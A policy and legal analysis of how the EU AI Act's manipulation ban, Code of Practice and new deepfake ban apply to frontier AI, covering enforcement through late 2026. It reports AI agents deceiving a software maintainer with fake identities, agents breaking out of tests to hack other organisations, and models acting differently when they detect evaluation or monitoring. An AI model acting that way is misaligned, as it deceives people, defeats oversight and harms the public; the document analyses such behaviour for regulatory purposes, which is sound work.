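Some models might behave well only while their developers are testing them. The European Commission describes a very similar case, in which a system learns to recognise an evaluation, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The Commission calls this "particularly dangerous" because it defeats human oversight, and says the ban may apply if significant harm is reasonably likely.

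A deceptive model fits the elements of the ban better than one might expect. It misleads its developers about how it behaves, and they may decide to release a product they would otherwise have held back. The Act also covers harm to people other than those deceived, so the victims could be members of the public who use the product after release.

The main difficulty is timing. The Act does not cover testing before release, so deception during testing breaks no rule. The Act applies once the product is on the market, but by then the developers have already decided to release it. A regulator would probably have to show that the released system was still deceiving someone, such as a customer checking whether it was safe, and that this deception was likely to cause serious harm.

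It would also be unclear whom to blame. The regulator would have to fine the company the system had misled, and the company could argue that it had no way to foresee the harm. That argument would fail if the company's staff had noticed warning signs and released the product anyway.

The ban therefore does not apply to a model that misleads its developers before release, and would apply after release only in unusual circumstances. Article 55 suits the problem better because its duties cover risks from a model's development.

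### The fake identities in the British tests

In July 2026, AISI tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, on a cybersecurity challenge. It gave them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to find out what they could do. According to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026), agents went beyond the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

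Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the deception was "a by-product of pursuing the task". Under the European Commission's reading, the ban could still apply. Using false identities is a clear example of a deceptive technique, and the agent sought a decision that the maintainer would not have made if fully informed.

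The maintainer's refusal makes the case harder. The Commission says that effects on behaviour need only be likely, and the words "the objective, or the effect" suggest that a failed attempt could count. But the Act also refers to techniques "causing" people to take a decision, and the agent failed to do that. A court that read the ban narrowly might therefore require at least one successful deception, or evidence that other maintainers would probably have been fooled.

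If the agent had succeeded, people who installed the software could have suffered significant harm. The Act would cover that harm even though they had never dealt with the agent.

The test itself almost certainly did not break the Act. AISI is a British public body doing research outside the EU, under conditions different from those in which companies normally offer the models. The exclusion for testing does not cover trials in real-world conditions, so internet access might have caused legal problems for a similar test in the EU. But the Act defines such trials as tests of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended this agent to deceive a maintainer.

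The answer would probably differ for a company that sold a similar agent in the EU without adequate safeguards. If the agent regularly used false identities to get harmful code accepted, the ban should apply, because significant harm would be reasonably likely. Now that AISI has published its findings, such a company would also struggle to claim it could not have foreseen the behaviour.

### Does the effects test reach general-purpose models?

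The ban on manipulative AI can arguably reach deceptive general-purpose models, because the Article 5 bans apply to general-purpose systems as well as specialised ones. A harmful effect is enough under the manipulation ban, even if the provider meant well or the system learned the technique by itself, and the harm need only be reasonably likely. A company that builds a chatbot on a deceptive model therefore cannot lawfully sell it in the EU if the chatbot's deception is likely to cause serious harm. If no safeguard worked, the company would have to keep the chatbot off the market.

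The ban covers AI systems, and a model by itself is not a system. This distinction matters most when a developer publishes only a model's weights. The developer then offers no chatbot that the ban could cover, and companies that build products on the model have to make sure those products comply. But most leading developers also sell their own chatbots and agents, which are systems. The ban could force such a company to withdraw its chatbot while leaving the underlying model legal.

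The need to prove harm is a more serious limit. A general-purpose chatbot might deceive people in one conversation in a million, usually about something trivial. A regulator would have to decide whether the few serious cases make significant harm "reasonably likely" for the product as a whole, and the Commission's guidelines don't say how often such cases must occur. The regulator could much more easily act against a product that repeatedly manipulates people in the same way, such as the companion that makes users feel guilty.

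The European Commission says the ban protects any natural person, including outside commercial settings, so it protects developers and software maintainers as well as consumers. Deceiving another AI system would not be enough by itself, because the ban requires an effect on a human decision.

This requirement also excludes many of the dangers that worry researchers. The manipulation ban would not apply to a model that copied itself to another computer or attacked a power station without misleading anyone. It also would not apply to a model that helped an amateur make a deadly pathogen by answering questions honestly, because the model would not be manipulating the amateur.

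The effects test extends the ban to some products built on deceptive general-purpose models, but the ban does not prohibit a model's ability to deceive. The Act addresses that ability separately in its rules for models, under which the Code of Practice treats "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk.

### No known case so far

No authority appears to have publicly brought a case under the manipulation ban, and no court ruling on it has attracted wide attention, though some national proceedings may have gone unreported. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) appeared in October, more than a year after the bans became enforceable. The lab incidents involved OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked other firms (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026), and hacking a computer does not in itself manipulate a person.

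Anyone can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions an official complaint tool. Where the AI Office supervises both a model and the chatbot built on that model, it could use what it learned about the model's deceptive behaviour when examining the chatbot.

Authorities may often prefer other laws. EU consumer law also prohibits misleading and aggressive business practices, even when they do not cause significant harm. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, bans designs that deceive or manipulate users. The Commission used that law in January 2026 to open an investigation into X over sexual images made with its Grok chatbot, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The manipulation ban is probably most useful where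 these laws do not apply, such as when an AI agent deceives someone who is neither a customer nor a platform user.

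## July 2025 to December 2026: the Code of Practice and first enforcement

Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks, but not to any defined level. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting this duty. Signing is voluntary, and companies can use the fact that they follow the Code as evidence, but not conclusive proof, that they comply with the Act.

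Two of the Code's chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover all general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, covers only models with systemic risk. Nine independent experts, including the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, drafted this chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits each signatory to keeping the systemic risks from its models "acceptable" and lets it determine what that means.

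### Four risks that every signatory must assess

A signatory has to look for any systemic risk its model might pose, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. Whatever it finds, it must always assess these four:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model could make it much easier to attack people with such weapons, or make an attack much worse.
2. Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
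3. Cyber offence: the model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for instance against critical infrastructure.
4. Harmful manipulation: the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions.

Recital 110 of the Act already listed most of these dangers, but it imposes no duties. Under the Code, the developer of a model that might help with pathogens must run the biology tests even if no customer has asked about biology. The fourth risk is broader than the ban on manipulative AI in one respect, because the company has to consider what its model could do to a whole population, and a regulator does not need to prove that a particular person is likely to suffer significant harm.

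### How a company decides what is acceptable

Each signatory writes a "Safety and Security Framework" that explains how it will manage these risks. For each of the four risks, the company defines "risk tiers", levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

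The company also sets acceptance criteria, which describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin because tests can miss abilities and users may find ways around safeguards.

Before releasing a model, the company identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The company may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until the risks are acceptable. Depending on the problem, it may have to restrict access, postpone the release, or withdraw a model it has already released.

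The company must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and the AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of that confirmation.

### A model that crosses a cyber tier

Suppose a company has defined three tiers for cyber offence.

| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards the company has promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain known attacks and write simple malicious software | Training the model to refuse obvious requests |
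| 2 | Break into an ordinary company's network with some human help | Filters on requests and answers, monitoring of accounts |
| 3 | Find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them without help | Full abilities only for vetted security teams, much stronger protection of the weights |

Its existing models are in tier 2. Halfway through training a new one, the company runs a short automatic test. The Code requires such tests at points the company has chosen in advance, for example each time the computing power used in training doubles. The new model solves some problems that no earlier model could, so the company tests it more thoroughly and brings in outside evaluators.

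The model breaks into four of ten well-defended test networks without help. The company's Framework places a model in tier 3 if it breaks into at least half. But the evaluators had only a few weeks, and a determined criminal with better tools might get better results from the model. The company therefore applies its safety margin and treats the model as tier 3.

With only the tier 2 safeguards, the risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria, so it cannot release the model. The company adds new filters, restricts the strongest abilities to vetted security teams, and improves the protection of the weights. It then repeats the assessment, with evaluators trying to get past the filters. If they often succeed, the company has to strengthen the safeguards further, but if they rarely do, it may conclude that the risk is acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report with its reasons, normally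 by the day of release, and does not have to wait for an answer.

At the end of this process, the model can still break into the test networks. The Code allows this because its limits apply to the risk that remains after safeguards. The company also chose every number that mattered, including the 50% threshold and how often evaluators were allowed to get past the filters. A competitor with an equally capable model could have set the threshold at 80% and released its model with weaker safeguards.

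### Who draws the line

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code lets providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk but requires them to do so in advance, so they cannot loosen their standards just before a release.

This is right about the Code's purpose but a little optimistic about its effect. A company can update its Framework at any time, including two weeks before release, when it can already know how the new model performs. It would have to record how and why it changed the document, and the AI Office would see the change, which makes moving a tier for convenience embarrassing but does not prevent it.

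In the Framework, a company must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed with a model, and if so, how. The company could comply by writing that none do.

An earlier draft of the Code seems to have been firmer. METR (2025), a Californian organisation that tests AI models, wrote a template Framework based on the final Code, with a section on how to determine whether risks are acceptable. Its earlier template, based on the third draft from March 2025, instead began with "known unacceptable risks" and how the company would detect and reduce them, although the company would still have listed those risks itself.

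Shortly before the Code was finished, experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argued for defining an unacceptable level of risk. They thought this would sharpen the debate by making people decide how much risk they were willing to accept. Definite thresholds would also clarify when a company had to take stronger precautions.

In the chapter's recitals, Samwald and colleagues justify flexibility on the grounds that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". In 2025 no test could reliably measure how much a model would help a criminal, and a threshold tied to a poor test would soon have been useless. The danger of a cyber capability also depends on how well the targets defend themselves, which changes over time.

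These are better reasons for not fixing a number than for leaving the whole question to companies. For instance, the Code could have declared it unacceptable to release a model that gives amateurs working instructions for a pathogen, and let the provider choose the test. The AI Office could then have objected to a Framework that allowed such a release. As the Code stands, the Office has to argue that the company's criteria are inadequate, without an official standard to compare them with.

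The Code may still have made companies more careful. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that it would make their practices safer, because it spelled out duties that the Act had stated only in general terms. Several leading developers already had voluntary safety policies with capability thresholds. The Code gave signatories a reason to keep such policies and gave the AI Office access to the unpublished parts.

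### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI, which owned X, signed only the safety and security chapter. It had objected most strongly to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required.

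The list that the European Commission (2025) published in August 2025 also included Aleph Alpha, the German company that had fought the October 2023 proposal on very capable models. It included no major Chinese developer.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. Meta therefore has to show in some other way that it assesses and reduces systemic risks. If it has no equivalent of the Code's Framework, the AI Office has less to check Meta's decisions against. All providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

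### The AI Office starts work

For the first year, the AI Office could only ask providers to cooperate. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They include interviewing a company's staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

The AI Office is small for this task. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people. Agence Europe had reported earlier that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Fortune had reported that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

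The AI Office has outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Whistleblowers at AI companies can also contact the office directly.

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted regulators to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. A Commission official said the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

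### Requests for information

The AI Office used its powers within a month of receiving them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents model providers.

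One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered how they protected their models, whether they used independent outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies were asked for the summaries and for details of how they complied with copyright law. Most of the requests therefore concerned data and copyright, which have little to do with dangerous capabilities.

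The Commission did not name the companies at first. In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. In November she said that the largest companies had answered the first safety questions and that the AI Office was analysing the replies.

By then the Commission had more urgent questions. In July, about 700 agents running on two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations in tests, and Google reported a similar case in September. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

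On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about these incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. That is a serious weakness in a system that relies on self-reporting, because the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting only when they learn that their model was involved.

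The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent investigation after an incident. The AI Office can do its own evaluation, but otherwise depends largely on the company's account of what went wrong.

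Some newspapers called the October inquiry an investigation. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, telling ECO that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations were possible. The table shows how far the Commission appears to have gone by early December 2026.

| Step | Used against model providers? |
|---|---|
| Informal talks | Yes, including with OpenAI and Anthropic in July |
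| Request for information (Article 91) | Yes, in August and November |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | None announced |
| Request to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model (Article 93) | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | None announced |

The rules of procedure for fines were not ready either. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October draft under which the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Each of six types of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would give the Commission plenty of time for difficult cases, but suggests it does not expect to decide them quickly.

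### When a model escapes from a test

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because they happened during tests and the Act does not apply to testing before release. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported in September that legal experts doubted how far the Commission's powers extended to such cases.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official said the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The companies may dispute this, because a model that breaks into a server is not obviously being "placed on the market". The Commission's position is much stronger if the provider was already selling the same model in the EU, since Article 55 then applies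 anyway.

Even on the Commission's reading, the duties begin after the model has escaped. A company that tests a dangerous unreleased model behind weak barriers would not break any rule until the barriers failed. The Code is stronger here because signatories agree to manage risks throughout development, but companies that have not signed it have not made that commitment.

### Mythos: a model the Commission could not get

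In spring 2026 the Commission wanted to examine Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU spent months asking for access before Anthropic agreed in June. Anthropic had also offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe.

The duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, and Anthropic had signed the Code, but the Commission could not yet enforce those duties. Virkkunen said at the time that access to models, where necessary, would become mandatory in August 2026. Because the enforcement powers came a year after the duties, the Commission had to rely on a company's goodwill when it wanted to examine a potentially dangerous model.

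The Commission could now demand access and fine a provider that refused. A provider might still argue that a model it had kept out of the EU was outside the Commission's authority. A ban on dangerous capabilities would have faced the same difficulty in the spring, since the Commission could not have established what Mythos could do without testing it or relying on others who had.

### Astra: a release at the highest cyber level

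OpenAI classifies its models under its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in which "Critical" is the highest level. Under the 2025 version, if a model reached this level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began releasing Astra two days later.

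OpenAI took its policy into account. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This is close to what the company in the example did when it reached tier 3. OpenAI rated the model's capability as critical and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

It is harder to tell whether that judgement was right. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one of OpenAI's internal tests of computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with the previous model to 3.4% with Astra. But OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Astra sometimes recognised that it was being watched and adjusted its explanations. The 3.4% figure is less reassuring if a model behaves differently when it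 detects a test.

The Act did not require OpenAI to get the Commission's permission before releasing Astra. The AI Office had sent its first requests for information only about ten days before the release, and the Commission has announced no restriction on Astra since. The Commission may have asked for changes privately or concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. There is no public evidence that EU rules altered the release.

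In October Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that, in her opinion, a company should not put a system on the market if the company itself calls it very dangerous. The Act contains no such rule. Under the Code, a signatory can release a model that would be very dangerous without safeguards if it decides its safeguards are good enough.

### How close is this to a conditional prohibition?

For a company that has signed it, the Code works like a conditional ban on capabilities. The risk tiers depend mainly on what a model can do, and the company may not proceed while the risk is unacceptable. The Code also goes further than the Act's power to withdraw a model, because it can stop development or internal use as well as release.

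But the company sets the criteria for this condition, so a strict Framework could keep a dangerous model off the market for months, while a lax one might never stop any model. Breaching the Code does not automatically break the law, so to impose a fine the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act itself, for example by failing to reduce a systemic risk under Article 55. Since nobody approves the company's decision in advance, the model could be in use for a long time before the Commission made its case.

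The AI Office could bring the system closer to a real prohibition without changing the law. It could tell a provider that its highest cyber tier was too permissive, evaluate the model, and use Article 93 if the provider refused to add safeguards. One such case would give other companies a good idea of what the Commission considered unacceptable. In November 2026 three organisations, including the French Center for AI Safety and Pour Demain, asked for this kind of follow-up in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They wanted the Commission to go beyond requests for information and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

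## 2026: the ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes

While the AI Office was preparing to enforce the rules for models, the Parliament and the Council added to Article 5 for the first time. They banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban covers apps made for this purpose, but it can also cover a general image generator even if its maker forbids such images.

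### The Grok images

In late December 2025, xAI added an image-editing tool to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Within days, people were using it to make realistic sexual images of women and girls. AI Forensics, a non-profit organisation in Paris, estimated that users made at least 6,700 such images on 5 and 6 January, according to *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Regulators said that some of the images showed minors. A Commission spokesperson called the content "appalling" and "clearly illegal".

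Existing laws dealt mainly with the images rather than the tool that made them. France made this point about child abuse material in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of comments from 21 governments. It argued that criminal law mostly applies after the event, and that the Digital Services Act covers the distribution of such material on large platforms but not its creation. The ban on manipulative AI did not fit the case either, because Grok was not influencing the victims' decisions.

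### Governments add a ban to the Omnibus

The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, a few weeks before the Grok images appeared, and had not suggested any change to Article 5. Spain asked the other governments to add a ban, and called this a "red line" in the negotiations. (It dated the images to December 2024, apparently by mistake.)

Spain's draft borrowed from the ban on manipulation. It covered systems that show identifiable people in intimate, sexual or otherwise private situations without their consent, if the system has "the objective, or the effect" of creating a false impression and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. France proposed a simpler ban on systems "designed to" generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content without consent. That wording might not have covered Grok, because xAI could have argued that it designed the tool for general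 picture editing.

Other governments had reservations. Finland opposed adding new bans because they could delay the Omnibus, which had to be in force before the high-risk requirements started to apply on 2 August 2026. Ireland supported a ban but wanted careful wording to avoid unintended consequences. Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU laws.

Belgium also supported the aim but did not want it to delay the Omnibus. It said it would pay close attention to what the Council's Legal Service, which advises the governments, concluded about including the ban. Belgium did not specify the legal problem, but one possible doubt was whether a bill meant to simplify the Act was the right place for a new prohibition. The governments included the ban in their negotiating position on 13 March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

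### Why "capable of" disappeared

The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) shows the two institutions' drafts side by side. The Council wanted to ban any system "capable of generating, manipulating or reproducing" the material, but it defined "capable" narrowly. A system would count only if producing the material was its intended purpose, or if this was a foreseeable result and the system lacked effective safeguards. Without that definition, the ban would have come close to a capability prohibition and might have covered most good image generators.

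The Parliament's draft of 26 March covered systems that generate realistic sexual images or videos of identifiable people without their consent. It exempted companies that had effective safety measures and kept them working after release. It also stated the ban would not prevent providers from "developing any capabilities" of this kind. Unlike the Council's draft, it did not cover audio or include a separate clause on child sexual abuse material.

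The drafts also treated safeguards differently. The Parliament made them an exception to the ban, so a company would probably have had to show that its safeguards worked. Under the Council's draft, an authority would probably have had to show that safeguards were missing, because their absence was part of the offence. The final text follows the Council on this point.

By 17 April, negotiators had a compromise that replaced "capable of generating" with "generates" and kept the Council's two cases almost unchanged. They also added a recital to protect the development of technical capabilities, as the Parliament wanted. Deleting "capable of" therefore sent a political signal more than it changed what the ban covers.

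Two later changes weakened the ban slightly. The final text requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, whereas both institutions had originally written "effective". The final recitals also omit the Council's explanation that an output can be reproducible even if users need special prompts or several attempts, although a regulator could still argue this from the article itself.

| Text | Systems covered | Safeguards |
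|---|---|---|
| Spain's proposal | Systems that create false intimate content of real people and are likely to cause significant harm | Not mentioned |
| France's proposal | Systems "designed to" create the material | Not mentioned |
| Council position, 13 March | Systems "capable of" creating it, in two defined cases | A general system is illegal if it lacks "effective" safeguards |
| Parliament position, 26 March | Systems that create sexual images or videos of real people without consent | "Effective" safeguards exempt the company |
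| Final text, 8 July | Systems that create the material, in nearly the same two cases | A general system is illegal if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards |

Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* dates the deal to 7 May. Neither institution had adopted its position by 11 March, the date some press coverage gives for a political deal. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 on 16 June, with 174 abstentions. Members were voting on the whole Omnibus, including the delay to the high-risk rules, so the abstentions do not show how many had doubts about the ban. Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Council approved the text on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days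 before the deadline that had worried Finland.

### What the final text prohibits

The final wording is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Formally it adds two points to Article 5, one on intimate material and one on child sexual abuse material, with the same conditions for both. A provider may not place a system on the EU market or put it into service if either:

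1. generating or manipulating such material is the system's intended purpose; or
2. the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that the provider has observed or others have reported.

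The ban therefore applies both to systems made for this purpose and to general systems that lack these safeguards.

The rule for deployers, meaning companies and public bodies that use AI, is narrower. They break the ban only if they use a system in order to produce the material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected image generator for ordinary work does not break the ban if the generator accidentally produces a forbidden image. Someone who uses AI privately is not a deployer under the Act, so national criminal law would normally apply to a teenager who makes a nude image of a classmate, while the Act applies to the company that supplied the tool.

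The Brussels Times rightly described the measure as a ban on "some" sexual deepfakes. The provision on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It does not cover cartoons, images of invented adults, or realistic pictures of people in underwear if no intimate parts are visible and no explicit activity takes place. Making an existing nude photograph more revealing counts as manipulation, but improving its contrast does not.

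The ban does not apply to images of adults who have given explicit consent to them. Child sexual abuse material has no such exception, but defences under national law still apply to people who have a legitimate reason to handle it. The recitals give the examples of police investigations and testing whether a system complies with the ban. The second example matters because a company or regulator may have to try to get past a system's safeguards to find out whether they work.

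### A dedicated "nudifier" app

Suppose a company sells an app that turns a photograph of any clothed person into a realistic nude image. Producing such images is the app's intended purpose, so the company may not sell it in the EU. An authority would not have to find a victim or prove that anyone suffered harm.

The company might rename the app an "artistic photo editor" and leave nudity out of its advertising. The authority would then find it harder to prove the intended purpose, but it could turn to the second case. If the app reliably undresses people and has no serious safeguards, it is illegal whatever the company calls it.

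Making users tick a box to confirm that they have permission would probably not be enough, because they can tick it without asking the person shown. According to the recitals, an app meant for making intimate images needs a way to reliably collect and demonstrate that person's consent. An app that let adults edit only verified pictures of themselves could remain legal.

If the company had built its app on another firm's image model, the ban would apply only to the app. The ban may still be hard to enforce, since people can run such apps anonymously from outside the EU.

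### A general image generator with weak filters

In the second, harder case, a company sells a generator that makes pictures for advertisements, games and school projects. Its terms of use forbid sexual images of real people, and a filter blocks requests that contain words such as "naked". But users soon discover that they can get the same images by rewording their requests.

After the Grok scandal, the company could hardly claim that it had not foreseen sexual deepfakes. They are also reproducible, because different users can generate them with ordinary prompts and without altering the software. Whether the generator is legal therefore depends on its safeguards.

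Safeguards suggested in the recitals include removing harmful material from the training data, training the system to refuse, checking finished images before users see them, and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the system from producing the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood that it will. A list of forbidden words does not meet that standard, so a company that relies on such a list alone may not put its generator on the market until it improves the safeguards.

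Suppose the company then checks every finished image, and only one in 1,000 attempts to make a forbidden image succeeds. If users make 100,000 attempts a day, the generator still produces about 100 forbidden images. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" this, while the recital accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood, and neither sets a numerical limit. A regulator would probably compare the generator with its competitors and look at how quickly the company fixes failures that users report, so the standard should rise as filters improve.

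A company that releases a system openly cannot repair the copies people have downloaded. Under the recitals, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the company released the system. Retraining an image generator on pornography is probably a "significant technical modification", for which the original company would not be responsible. It is less clear whether the company would be responsible if a user can remove the safety filter by deleting one line of code.

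Based on the available account, the new ban would probably have covered Grok's editing tool, because users could easily produce the images and any safeguards evidently failed to prevent thousands of them. But the estimate of 6,700 is for "sexual images" and may include images that revealed no intimate parts, which the ban does not cover.

The AI Office would generally be responsible for a case like Grok, partly because the chatbot is built into a very large platform. The office can impose the high fines for prohibited practices, and it can also make a company pay for each day it fails to comply with an order.

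### Is it a use ban or a conditional prohibition?

There is a good case for calling this an ordinary use ban. The nudifier app is illegal because of its purpose, and a deployer breaks the law only by using a system for a forbidden purpose. The recitals expressly protect developing the technical ability to generate images, and the negotiators removed "capable of" from the main clause. A company may keep on its servers a model that could produce sexual deepfakes, or sell products based on it that reliably refuse to make them. On this reading, the rule on safeguards only stops companies from avoiding the ban by claiming they never intended a use they could easily foresee.

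But a company can break the second part of the ban without wanting anyone to make sexual deepfakes. The image generator's intended purpose is harmless, and the company forbids the use that makes the generator illegal. The generator's legality depends on what ordinary users can get it to produce and whether its safeguards prevent this. If two companies sold generators based on the same model, and only one had adequate safeguards, only that company's generator would be legal. The second part of the ban therefore fits the definition of a conditional prohibition.

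For dedicated apps, the new rule is a use ban, but the second reading is more convincing for general systems. The article even lists "capabilities" among the features that can make the forbidden output foreseeable. However, the condition concerns the finished product, so the ban would not apply if the underlying model could produce forbidden images but the product reliably blocked them.

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) summarises the May deal and similarly lists systems sold for this purpose separately from those sold without reasonable safety measures.

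Unlike the manipulation ban, the new ban does not require a regulator to show significant harm. Spain's draft contained that condition, but legislators left it out of the final text because they considered non-consensual intimate material abuse in itself. A regulator can therefore test a general system, see whether it produces forbidden images, and examine its safeguards. This works because people can usually recognise the forbidden output, and because preventing it has little effect on legitimate users.

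### How Article 5 can be changed

The Commission cannot add a ban by itself. Under Article 97, it can use delegated acts to change or supplement certain parts of the Act, including the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold for models with systemic risk, but not Article 5, which contains the bans. New guidelines could only explain the existing bans.

A new ban therefore needs the full legislative procedure, starting with a proposal from the Commission. The Parliament can ask for a proposal but cannot force the Commission to make one. However, the Parliament and the Council can add a ban to an existing proposal, as they did with the Omnibus. If the Commission opposes an amendment, the Council normally needs unanimity to adopt it.

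This route took about seven months from the first Grok images to the publication of the ban, compared with more than three years for the original Act. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because the Omnibus was already under negotiation and the approaching deadline for the high-risk rules put pressure on everyone to finish. Supporters of another ban, including one on frontier capabilities, might have to wait for a new proposal.

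Article 112(1) is supposed to provide a more regular opportunity. It requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses need changing, and to report its findings to the Parliament and the Council. An assessment could lead to a proposal to change the law, but does not change it directly.

The Omnibus says little about what these reviews have concluded. It mentions the duty to review Article 5, but justifies the new ban by "technological and societal developments", including the widespread use of systems that generate the material, and cites no finding from a review. The Commission made its proposal more than a year after the Act entered into force, when the first annual review should already have taken place, but it proposed no new ban. Governments and members of the Parliament made the first addition to Article 5 in response to a scandal.

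## November 2023 to November 2026: what the EU has said about international red lines

As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the Council appears to have called for an international ban on any capability of frontier models. The Parliament came closer in November, when it asked for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The Hungarian government wanted a European body with the power to stop risky development.

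European politicians who call for global action on AI can mean a slower pace of development, joint evaluations by governments, or a prohibition. Suppose again that a new model can help an amateur make a pathogen. If developers agreed to slow down, the model would arrive later. If governments evaluated models together, someone other than the developer would probably learn of the danger. Only a prohibition would bar the developer from releasing the model.

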